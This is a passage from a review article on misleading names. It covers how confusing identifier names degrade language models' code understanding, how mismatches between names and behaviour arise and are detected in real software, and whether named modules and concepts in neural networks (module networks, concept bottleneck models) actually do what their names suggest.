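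There were four main tasks. In matching, the model decides whether a short description fits a program. Half the descriptions are wrong, so guessing would score 50%. In search, the model ranks programs by how well they fit a description. The score is 100 divided by the position of the right program, averaged over all searches, so it is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

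In the summarising task, the model describes the program in one sentence. The score (ROUGE-L) measures how many words that sentence shares, in the same order, with a description written by a person. In the completion task, the model sees the beginning of a function, without any description of its purpose, and writes the rest. The score is the percentage of functions that pass a set of tests.

| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
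|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching | GPT-4o mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Search | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
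| Summarising | GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Summarising | Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Summarising | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Summarising | GPT-4o mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
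| Completion | GPT-4o mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The paper appeared in 2026, but all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

Confusing names gave the lowest score in every row. Shen and colleagues give two figures for GPT-3.5-turbo's matching with anonymous names, 67.6 here and 71.5 elsewhere, but both are well above its score with confusing names. In search, GraphCodeBERT's score fell less than that of CodeBERT, which has the same design but no information about how values pass from one variable to another. The extra information may have helped GraphCodeBERT rely less on names.

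Completion was the exception to the usual order. All four models did better with anonymous names than with similar ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with anonymous names than with the originals. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that a synonym can bring in unwanted associations that a placeholder lacks, which would mean that a roughly correct name can be worse than a meaningless one.

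The summarising scores are harder to interpret than the others. A model that sees `var0` may describe the program correctly but lose points for using different words from the person's description. The score is also crude. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the words and symbols of each program, leaving only a jumble of informative words, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.0, the same as it did on intact programs with anonymous names. They did not find a comparable pattern in the other tasks.

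### Answers that follow the borrowed names

Scores could have dropped because confusing names remove the help that the original names gave, or because they also lead the model to the wrong answer. In the matching task, the models mostly erred by rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o mini accepted 77% of correct descriptions with original names and only 39% with confusing ones. This does not distinguish the two causes, since a model might reject descriptions by default when the names give it too little information.

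Shen and colleagues therefore gave the models a choice between two descriptions, one of the actual program and one of the donor program.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

With anonymous names, three of the four models chose almost as well as with the originals, so they evidently didn't need the original names to tell the two descriptions apart. With confusing names, the same three models picked the donor's description 21% to 27% of the time. The loss of useful clues cannot explain this, so the borrowed names must have pulled the models towards the wrong answer. GPT-3.5-turbo was not simply guessing, even though its 52% with confusing names is close to chance, because it got 81% with anonymous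 names.

Summaries of confusingly named programs also shifted toward the donor's description. They were closer to it than to a random unrelated description, but closest to the correct one. So the models more often mixed the two programs than described only the donor.

One completion from GPT-3.5-turbo shows a complete switch. The original function computes the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean. Its first line works out the mean. With names borrowed from another program, and slightly simplified, the model saw this:

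```
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still computes a mean, regardless of the variable's name. GPT-3.5-turbo continued by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference. It completed the function correctly with the original names and with anonymous ones. In another version, Shen and colleagues swapped two of the program's own names, so that the plain mean was stored as `mean_absolute_deviation`. The model immediately returned that variable, as if it already held the final result.

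When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, replacing a function name harmed summaries most, followed by a parameter and then a local variable. This was true even though function names appeared only about once per program and parameters about three times. Avidan and Feitelson found something similar in people, who judged parameters more helpful than local variables 79% of the time. A function's name and parameters come first and describe its overall job, whereas a reader can often work out what a local variable holds from the line that computes it.

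### Attempts to reduce the effect

Shen and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt would make models less reliant on misleading names. They added worked examples of renamed programs, told the models that the names might have been altered, and instructed them to replace every name with a placeholder before summarising the program. Several scores on confusing programs improved, but all the models still did worse on them than on the originals. Even with the best of these prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower than they did on programs that had placeholders from the start. The misleading names apparently still influenced models that had been told to discard them.

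Shen and colleagues instead changed the training data for three smaller models. Training on anonymised programs roughly halved the gap in summarising scores between programs with original names and those with confusing names. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the gap shrank from 9.9 points to 4.8. Part of the gap closed because the three models scored between 1 and 2 points lower on well-named programs. Training on an equal mix of original and anonymised programs reduced that loss but raised scores on confusing programs by less than a point.

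Gao and colleagues had already tried a more elaborate remedy, CREAM. They train a model on each program's names alone, on everything except the names, and on the two together. When the model makes a prediction, they remove the contribution of the names alone. In the sorting example, `f` by itself favors "open", and with that contribution removed, the model can then predict "sort" from the loops that swap values. The model still uses names in combination with the rest of the code.

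CREAM improved CodeBERT's function-naming score by 37.9% on programs with randomly substituted names and by 0.5% on unaltered programs. So a model can become less influenced by misleading names without getting worse at reading good ones. On the renamed programs, CREAM improved defect detection by only 8.3% and program classification by only 1.9%.

### When the code settles the answer

A model that uses names to guess a program's purpose is not necessarily making a mistake. Purpose is partly a matter of intention, and a short piece of code may not reveal it. Shen and colleagues therefore added a task in which the code alone determines the answer. They asked models for the type of a variable, meaning the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. Here is an invented example:

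```
total = []
total.append(price)
```

The name `total` suggests a number, but the square brackets create a list and `append` adds something to it, so the variable must be a list. Shen and colleagues collected 317 variables from 217 projects whose type is likewise determined by the code, removed comments and annotations that revealed the type, and replaced only the variable's name.

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
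|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Anonymous | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Confusing | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Scores on the renamed versions did not differ significantly from scores on the original. The only significant difference was between GPT-4o mini's scores with confusing names and with anonymous names, and it did better with the confusing ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that names have a smaller and less consistent effect when the code near a variable is enough to answer the question.

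That is probably right, but the task also differs from the others in that it changes only one variable name, whereas the main tasks change all the names they can. Single variable names also had the least influence on summaries. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to ask for the type after renaming everything, or ask for a summary after renaming one variable in code whose purpose is obvious.

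### Reading without running

Avidan and Feitelson gave participants pen and paper but did not let them run the methods. Face/Off gave the models the text of each program but no documentation or tools. Shen and colleagues point out that professional developers use browsers, documentation and other tools to understand code. They add that their own results are not evidence that a language model couldn't do the same.

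Running the code might have corrected some of the mistakes in seconds. If the two readers who misunderstood `replaceChars` had tried it on "cold" with "cd" and "bt", they would have seen "bolt" and known it was not an ordinary find-and-replace. But a test helps only if the result would be different under the wrong interpretation. With "c" and "b", the result would have been "bold" under either interpretation, and the test would have seemed to confirm the mistake. A person who trusts the name may well choose a test like that, and so may a coding agent (a language model that can run programs and read the results). These experiments cannot show how often that would happen.

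These experiments also cannot show how often misleading names occur, because the experimenters chose the names that readers saw. Almost all the names in Face/Off's confusing programs are wrong, which rarely happens by accident, and Shen and colleagues describe the programs as stress tests. The names that misled professionals in `replaceChars` were almost right, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. To estimate how common misleading names are, researchers need to search existing software for names that do not fit the code.

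## Mismatches between names and behaviour in existing software

The misleading names that Fakhoury and colleagues planted in Java code came from a catalogue that Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol published in *Linguistic antipatterns* (2015). An antipattern is a recurring poor solution. To find antipatterns in naming, the three researchers began with a hundred files from three open-source Java projects: ArgoUML, Cocoon and Eclipse. They asked questions about each file, such as whether a method's name fitted the type of value it returned. They identified 17 types of mismatch in six families.

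Three families concern methods, and three concern attributes, which are variables that belong to a class or object. The table's last column gives the number of cases that the researchers' detection program later reported.

| Family | Types | Example | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method does more than its name suggests | 4 | `isValid` returns one of three values, not true or false | 1,184 |
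| Method does less than its name or comment suggests | 6 | `getMethodBodies`, in Eclipse, returns nothing | 1,842 |
| Method does the opposite | 2 | `isNavigateForwardEnabled` has a comment about navigating back | 883 |
| Attribute holds more than its name suggests | 2 | `target` holds a whole list | 3,626 |
| Attribute holds less than its name suggests | 1 | `stats` holds a single true-or-false value | 1,778 |
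| Attribute holds the opposite | 2 | `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT`, in Cocoon, has a comment that calls it an "exclude pattern" | 759 |

Java programmers expect a method whose name begins with `get` to return something. `getMethodBodies` instead puts its result in an object that the caller passes to it, and neither its name nor its declaration indicates where the result goes. Another method, `getImageData`, creates a new object on every call and overwrites the old one, although its class has an `imageData` attribute and a reader would expect the method to return the stored value.

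Matches in the "opposite" families are weaker evidence of a misleading name than they sound, because the detection program looks for antonyms in the name, type and comment and does not work out what the code does. For example, it reports a method called `disable` because the method returns a `ControlEnableState`, but the name is accurate if, as its comment says, the method disables some on-screen controls and returns a record of their earlier state.

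The program scanned 11 releases of ten projects, containing about 130,000 methods and 82,000 attributes. It reported 10,072 cases, affecting at most 3% of the methods and 7.5% of the attributes. In an earlier check on some of these projects, about 72% of its reports were correct. The cases are unevenly spread. The C++ library boost accounts for 528 of the 541 attributes whose name and type contain antonyms, so a single habit in one project may explain nearly all of them.

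Some mismatches are much more common than others. Only 88 of 17,065 methods (0.5%) whose names suggest they return a result return nothing. But 621 of 896 methods (69%) with names like `checkCollision` give no indication of whether the check succeeded or how to find out. This is so common that experienced programmers may no longer expect a `check` method to return an answer.

### What developers made of the mismatches

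Arnaoudova and colleagues showed code to 19 graduate students and 11 professionals who had not worked on it. Each participant rated one example of each of the 17 types of mismatch and eight examples without a mismatch. Overall, 69% of participants judged the mismatches poor or very poor practice, while the typical rating for the other examples was "good".

Opinions varied a lot by type of mismatch. More than 80% objected to a `get` method that returns nothing, but only 36% objected to one that does extra work, like `getImageData`. Some people also approved of code they had misunderstood. Three outsiders who thought `isValid` was good practice wrongly assumed that it had only two possible results.

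The researchers also asked 14 insiders about 47 mismatches in projects they worked on. The insiders judged the practice poor or very poor in 51% of cases and wanted to change the code in 56%, usually by renaming something. By the time the article appeared, they had removed five of the 47. A bad name may be harmless to insiders because they know the surrounding code, and they may also be lenient about their own work. Renaming a widely used method can also break other people's programs.

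### How names go stale

When insiders knew the history of a mismatch, the cause they gave most often (eight times) was that the code had changed after someone named it. They put seven cases down to a deliberate choice or personal preference, five to a lack of thought and two to reused code. Here is an invented example of the most common cause:

```
def load_settings(path):
    settings = read_file(path)
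    save_backup(settings)
    return settings
```

Suppose a programmer added the function's third line later, after losing some settings. The program still runs, and every other file still calls `load_settings`, so nothing prompts the programmer to change the name. Somebody who later calls the function just to look at the settings will also overwrite the last backup.

Researchers can study renamings because most projects record every saved revision. *Towards a Model to Appraise and Suggest Identifier Names* (Peruma, 2019) reviews an earlier survey in which developers attributed most renamings to changes in what the code did. Some renamings reverse a name's meaning, such as `chartTop` to `chartBottom`. Others remove a detail, such as `mPendingDeletedMessages` to `mPendingMessages`.

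In a study of 800 systems, Peruma and colleagues looked for refactorings, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, shortly before or after each renaming. Most renamings had no apparent connection with a refactoring. This doesn't contradict the survey, because a search for refactorings would miss the changes in behaviour that make a name out of date. When the two occurred together, the refactoring usually came first and the renaming soon after. Peruma and colleagues also tried to learn developers' reasons for renaming from the messages saved with each revision, but found them too vague.

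A renaming is better evidence that the old name was at fault when the code stays the same. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Spot and Refactor Inconsistent Method Names*, found 53,731 such renamings in 430 Java projects. Some only corrected spelling or reflected taste. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names*, used the same projects, excluded typo and formatting corrections, and asked three developers to judge 351 of the remaining renamings. The developers attributed 237 of them to a mismatch between name and code. The other 114 were changes such as `reservationSave` to `saveReservation`.

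Wang and colleagues inspected the rest themselves and were left with 2,443 genuine mismatches. In 58% of these, the developer had replaced part of the name with something unrelated. For example, a method called `getPropertyAssignments` only created and returned a "builder" object, and the developer renamed it `createBuilder`. In 34% the developer had added detail (`getAddress` became `getDestinationAddress`), and in 8% had removed it.

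These histories include only the names that somebody fixed. Wang and colleagues also checked a random 383 of the about 1.3 million methods that their procedure had classed as well named, and found mismatches in 17, or 4.4%. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 57,000 additional mismatches. The 2,443 fixed names leave out those that developers corrected while also changing the code, but most misleading names in these projects have probably not been fixed.

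### Checking a name against the code

A compiler doesn't object to a misleading name, so a program that looks for one needs some other idea of what the name should mean. The detector for the 17 antipatterns relies on rules that its designers wrote by hand. Høst and Østvold (2009), in *Debugging Method Names*, had a computer derive the rules from over a million methods in 100 Java programs. Their method has five steps:

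1. Split each method name into words, label the words as verbs, nouns and so on, and group names into patterns, such as all names that begin with `contains`.
2. Reduce each method's code to a list of yes-or-no properties. For example, does it return true or false, contain a loop or create an object?
3. For each common pattern, calculate the share of methods that have each property.
4. If that share is extremely high or low compared with the shares for other patterns, turn it into a rule.
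5. Report any method that breaks a rule for its pattern.

They illustrate this with a method from AspectJ, an extension of Java, which looks like this when slightly simplified:

```
public Field containsField(String name) {
    for (Field f : fields)
        if (f.getName().equals(name))
            return f;
    return null;
}
```

The name sounds like a yes-or-no question, but the method returns the field itself. It breaks three rules for `contains` methods: it does not return true or false, it returns an object, and the method's name includes that object's type. The program then looks for patterns whose rules the code does follow, and suggests a name beginning with `find`.

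Sometimes a mismatch is caused by a bug in the code rather than a bad name. Høst and Østvold's program flagged a method called `equals` in JXTA, a networking library. The method could return true when comparing a value with a piece of text, even though the text's own `equals` method would return false for the same pair. The program found no suitable replacement name, which makes sense because the code needed fixing.

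Liu and colleagues compare methods with one another and derive no explicit rules. They assume that methods with similar code should have similar names. They trained one neural network to turn names into lists of numbers, so that similar names get similar lists, and another to do the same for code. Given a new method, their program finds the known methods with the most similar names and those with the most similar code. It reports a mismatch if the method names in the two groups have no first word in common. For example, it would report a mismatch for `containsField` if the similar names began with `contains` or `has` and the methods with similar code had names beginning with `find` or `get`.

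Other checkers generate a new name for the code and compare it with the existing one. If the two share too few words, the checker reports a mismatch. The result can be wrong when the new name is poor or expresses the same meaning in different words.

*DeepBugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2018) checks whether names fit together where programmers use them, without comparing a method's name with its code. For example, JavaScript's `setTimeout` function takes a function followed by a waiting time. A programmer on one real project wrote `setTimeout(delay, fn)`, and the names show that the two arguments are in the wrong order.

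Collecting thousands of real mistakes like this one would take too long, so Pradel and Sen create them. They take calls from 100,000 JavaScript files, assume that most are correct, and swap the two values in each call. They represent each name by numbers that reflect the code it usually appears in, so `err` and `error` get similar numbers. They then train a neural network to tell the original calls from the swapped ones. Of two similar detectors, one looks for wrong operators, such as `+` or `<`, and the other for wrong values on either side of an operator.

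Some of DeepBugs' false alarms are more relevant to misleading names than the real bugs it found. It flagged a line that added a variable called `each` to a width, and another that compared a length with a variable called `is`. Both lines were correct, and both variables held numbers despite their names. Pradel and Sen count these warnings as false alarms because they were looking for faulty code, but the warnings would be useful to a programmer looking for misleading names.

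### How often the warnings are right

Precision here is the share of a checker's warnings that are correct.

| Checker | Tested on | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Arnaoudova and colleagues | A sample of reports | 72% |
| Høst and Østvold | 50 random reports | 70% |
| Pradel and Sen | 150 highly ranked warnings | 68% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,805 methods, half of them misnamed | 57% |
| Five learned checkers (Wang and colleagues) | Equal numbers of good and bad names | 53–56% |
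| The same five checkers | One bad name for every 531 good ones | 0.3–0.5% |

The first three figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of the warnings. In the tests with equal numbers of good and bad names, the learned checkers did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 50%.

Wang and colleagues tested five programs that check method names. Their precision fell sharply when there were many more good names to misjudge. One of the five, by Liu and colleagues, caught 70% of the bad names but also flagged 58% of the good ones. Among 5,320 methods, ten of them misnamed, it would give about 7 correct warnings and 3,100 false ones.

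The ratio of 1 to 531 is probably too pessimistic, because it counts the 4.4% of methods in which Wang and colleagues found mismatches by hand as correctly named. If about 4.6% of all names were bad and the checker still caught the same share of them, its precision would be around 5%, so a developer would still have to read about 20 warnings to find one misleading name.

Liu and colleagues had much better results when they sent renaming suggestions for 100 reported methods directly to the projects' developers. The developers accepted 70 of the suggestions, four of them after improving the new name. They agreed with another three but did not adopt them, rejected nine, and did not answer the other 18.

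The settings explain part of the difference. In this trial, the program compared each method with its 20 nearest neighbours and flagged only 2% of methods. Wang and colleagues compared each method with only one neighbour, which makes it more likely that the two groups of names share no first word. The question was also easier, because a developer may welcome a better name even if the old one misled nobody.

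### Language models as checkers

Wang and colleagues suggested in January 2025 that language models might do better than these specialised networks. A language model can read a whole method and describe what it does, which should help with the synonyms that cause errors in the simpler checkers.

There is still little evidence on how well language models correct method names. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025) had four models assess 496 method names from scientific software and suggest corrections. All four tended to make names longer. When LLaMA changed a name, the new one had on average 66% more words. A longer name can remove an ambiguity, but it also includes more details about the code, any of which can be wrong or become outdated.

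*Checkstyle+* (2025) adds a language model to Checkstyle, a program that checks Java code against style rules. It prompts the model to report names that break specific guidelines, for example on capital letters or special prefixes, and to warn about names that could be more descriptive. A method called `getDestinationAddress` that returned the sender's address could pass all these checks.

Neither work shows how many of a current model's warnings would be correct in an ordinary project, where most names are good. The name may also influence how the model interprets the code, as it did with the older models that Shen and colleagues tested. A checker could reduce this influence by hiding the method's name, asking the model to describe the code, and then comparing the description with the name.

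### Misuses that programmers share

All the checkers that learn from existing code treat common usage as correct. Høst and Østvold defend this with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning is its use in the language, though they call their procedure a "crude democratic process of voting". If most programmers misuse a name in the same way, these checkers accept the misuse as correct. Arnaoudova and colleagues' hand-written rules reported 621 of 896 `check` and `validate` methods for not confirming whether the check succeeded. A checker trained on those 896 methods would probably report few, if any, of the 621, because most of the methods it learned from behave the same way.

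Generated code can also distort the rule for a word. Høst and Østvold had to remove a large number of nearly identical `parse` methods from two projects for this reason. The rules may count careful but unusual naming as a mistake, too. In JUnit, a testing tool whose programmers are known to care about names, 3.5% of the methods covered by the rules broke one, compared with 1.0% in Eclipse. Høst and Østvold think this reflects a conflict between following convention and trying to improve on it.

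The function `is_valid_email`, which only looks for an "@", would probably pass every check described here. It returns true or false, as a function whose name begins with `is` should. If many other programmers have written equally careless email checks under similar names, it will look normal compared with theirs. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the function with the published standard for email addresses, or run it on `@@@` and see that it returns `True`.

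## Measurements of neural networks whose parts were named before training

A reader can check a function's name against its code, but the designer of a neural network often names a part while its weights are still random. The name affects what the part learns only if the designer also sets a training target that depends on the name. Researchers have measured whether the named parts of neural module networks, concept bottleneck models and mixture-of-experts language models came to do what their names suggest.

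### Modules called find, filter and count

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program whose steps are small neural networks called modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

Other software first draws boxes around the objects in a picture. The `find` module should then give a high probability to every box that contains a dog, `filter` should keep the probability high only for the black dogs, and `count` should turn each set of probabilities into a number. The sentence is true if the two numbers are equal. If the modules do what their names suggest, someone can look at the boxes each module picked to see why the network answered "false".

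Designers typically train these networks on the final answers alone. Suppose the sentence is "There are three black dogs" and the image also shows brown dogs. If `find` picks only the black dogs, `filter` can pass on whatever it receives and the answer will still be right, so training won't correct this. `find` can pick only the black dogs because the network that turns words into numbers processes the whole sentence, and its numbers for "dogs" may also reflect "black". Someone looking at the output of `find` would wrongly conclude that the network had failed to detect the brown dogs.

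*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured how well a network's modules did the jobs they were named for. The network took two photographs and a sentence about them, and predicted whether the sentence was true. The researchers supplied the right program for each sentence, so failures could not come from a badly chosen program.

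For 536 examples, people drew the boxes that each module should pick. A module picked a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5. The pick was correct if the area it shared with a box drawn by a person was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 for each example and averaged them. A perfect module could have reached an F1 of at most 0.89, because the software did not always draw a suitable box.

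| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, `find` | F1, `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` sees the picture | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| `count` only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| As above, with the other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| As above, with training on boxes instead | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
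| As above, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The first version judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a similar network without modules (71.7%), but its modules scored only 0.11. Its `count` module received both the probabilities and information about what was in each box, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and `count` still returned the right number, three.

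In the second version, `count` receives only the probabilities and adds them up. It can return three only if the earlier modules produce probabilities that add up to three, so reducing errors in the final answer now requires better output from `find` and `filter`. But simple addition can give the wrong count. Twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object, and two boxes around the same dog count as two dogs. The third version corrects for both problems with fewer than 300 adjustable weights, and its `count` still has no access to the picture.

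Hiding the other words in a sentence stops `find` from doing another module's work. When all of a sentence about llamas eating was visible, `find[llamas]` picked none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because it was looking for llamas that were eating and these were not. It picked the right boxes once the researchers hid every word except the one it was supposed to use. To train the modules on boxes, the researchers used a separate collection of pictures in which people had already marked the objects, and corrected `find` and `filter` directly whenever they picked the wrong boxes.

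With both changes, the modules reached 0.47, still only about half of the ceiling. Part of the gap comes from rare objects. `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so its name is a fair description for some inputs and almost false for others. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, since people find it hard to draw a box around water or grass.

### A layer of named concepts

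In a concept bottleneck model, designers train the named parts directly. The model first estimates whether each concept on a list applies to the input, then predicts the answer from these estimates. In a widely used test, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer is one of 200 species. People have labelled these attributes in the training photographs, so training can penalise the "black wings" unit whenever it is wrong about black wings.

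A user can also correct the model. A birdwatcher who sees that the wings are brown can set the "black wings" unit to "absent", and the model will predict the species again. The correction helps only if the last part of the model uses the unit as its name suggests.

Many of these models pass on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no, and small differences between probabilities can carry other information. In this invented example, half of the birds of each species have black wings, and the numbers are the outputs of the "black wings" unit:

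| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No black wings | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit classifies every bird's wing colour correctly. But its output also reveals the species, which wing colour alone cannot do here. Information that a named unit carries beyond what its name covers is called leakage.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y before anyone looks at the concepts. The mutual information I(c; y) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears, on average, once the value of c is known. Writing cᵢ for the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ for the unit's output, the leakage score is

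leakageᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

If the two species in the example are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true wing colour removes none of this uncertainty and the unit's output removes all of it, so the score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible. If the unit instead output 0.9 for all black-winged birds and 0.1 for all others, the score would be 0. Parisini and colleagues use a second score to check whether one concept's unit reveals more about the other concepts than it should.

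*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) sets a stricter condition, I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0. This means that once we know whether concept Cⱼ applies, the unit's output Zⱼ provides no further information about the input X. A "black wings" unit that also encoded the weather in the photograph would break this condition, even if the weather had nothing to do with the species. Ordinary training does not enforce the condition, because it penalises a unit for getting its concept wrong but not for encoding other information.

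### Odd and even digits

Leakage can let a model answer questions that its concepts give no information about. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The model had only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the experimenters removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test pictures.

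Both concepts were now false for every picture, so their correct values could not help tell odd from even. A model that relied on them should have been right about half the time, but the model was right about 69% of the time.

The "3" unit's output varies among digits that aren't 3s. It might give 0.02 to an 8, which looks a little like a 3, and 0.001 to a 1. The last part of the model can learn which of these small numbers tend to go with odd digits. In Lockhart and colleagues' version of the experiment, the model scored 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% when they rounded each probability to yes or no before passing it on.

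They also ran the test with the 3s and 4s left in. A model that used the two concepts only as named would get those digits right, about a fifth of the total, and would guess correctly on half of the rest. That comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The model with rounded values scored almost exactly that, at 59.6%, and the model with probabilities scored 64.2%.

Rounding also discards genuine doubt about whether a concept applies, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues recovered some of it by running the concept part repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounding each result and passing on the average. On artificial data in which doubt about the concept helped predict the answer, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. On the digits without 3s and 4s, accuracy stayed at chance, so the method seems to pass on the doubt without the leak.

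### Models with equal scores and unequal leakage

Leakage may not show up in the usual scores at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data. Both got more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the answers right. The researchers then replaced the units' outputs with the true values of the concepts, as a perfectly informed user would. For comparison, they trained a new final part on the true values from the start.

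One model matched this comparison, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. In another pair, whose concept accuracy was 100%, one model again matched the comparison and the other fell 67 points short. The last part of each leaky model had come to depend on information in the units' outputs that the true values do not contain, so correcting those outputs can make such a model worse.

Parisini and colleagues describe how this could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using a list of named concepts, one of which is the tumour's grade, or how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. During training, the grade unit may come to carry information about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

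In eight tests on five datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful but inexact predictor of how a model will respond to corrections. Giving more weight to the concepts during training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it in models that passed on continuous values, and too much weight made those models worse at the task.

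Almudévar and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on leakage by adding a training penalty to prevent it. The penalty pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. In one test, the models had to identify an object's shape, and the concepts covered other properties of the scene. An ordinary concept bottleneck model identified the shape 99.9% of the time. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, although both models still got every concept right. So about 75 percentage points of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information that the concept names do not cover.

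On the bird photographs, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%. The named attributes are probably much more informative about a bird's species than the concepts in the other test were about an object's shape.

### Shuffling the concept labels

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether models need the concepts to mean anything. Park gave each training picture the concept labels of another picture chosen at random, so a photograph of a trout might get the labels of a bicycle. The labels kept the same frequencies and combinations but no longer described the pictures. Park then retrained the models and tested them on pictures from 100 classes, where guessing would score 1%.

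A model that passed on only yes-or-no values scored 1.0%, as expected if it depends on the concepts. A "stochastic" model, which also represents how concepts occur together, scored 5.0%. A "label-free" model scored 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with the real labels.

Label-free models don't need people to record concepts. A language model proposes the list, and another network scores how well each concept fits each picture. The label-free model in Park's test had 892 concepts and passed on a continuous value for each. That many values can probably preserve most of what the underlying image network detected, whatever the concepts are called.

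The method normally drops concepts that the model fails to learn well. Park switched this filter off because it would have removed every shuffled concept. The test shows that an ordinary label-free model could be just as accurate if its concept names were wrong, but with the filter off, it does not show that they are wrong. The model also appears to make little use of its concepts as named. Giving it the true values of 50 randomly chosen concepts lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the same correction raised the yes-or-no model's accuracy from 62.0% to 64.0%.

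### A defence of leakage

Most of this research treats leakage as a fault to remove, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that useful models often need some. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, because recording them is expensive and nobody knows in advance which ones a task will require. A model with no concept for scales will have trouble recognising reptiles, and it cannot make up for the gap without leakage.

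Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the model keeps the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack, and if its information about each listed concept is in the part that a user's correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model for answering wrongly when all the concepts are set to their true values.

The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had a unit for each concept and 500 unnamed units that could carry any information. With the extra training term, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model remained more accurate as a user corrected more of the concepts.

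Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way by listing the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. Two training runs of the non-leaky model shared 4.5, so 4.3 is about as close as one could expect. Without the extra training term, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky one.

These results show that a model can use information outside its concepts without corrupting the named units. They are less reassuring about the "black wings" unit that also reveals the species, because in the model with 500 unnamed units, most of the additional information can pass through units that have no name to mislead a reader.

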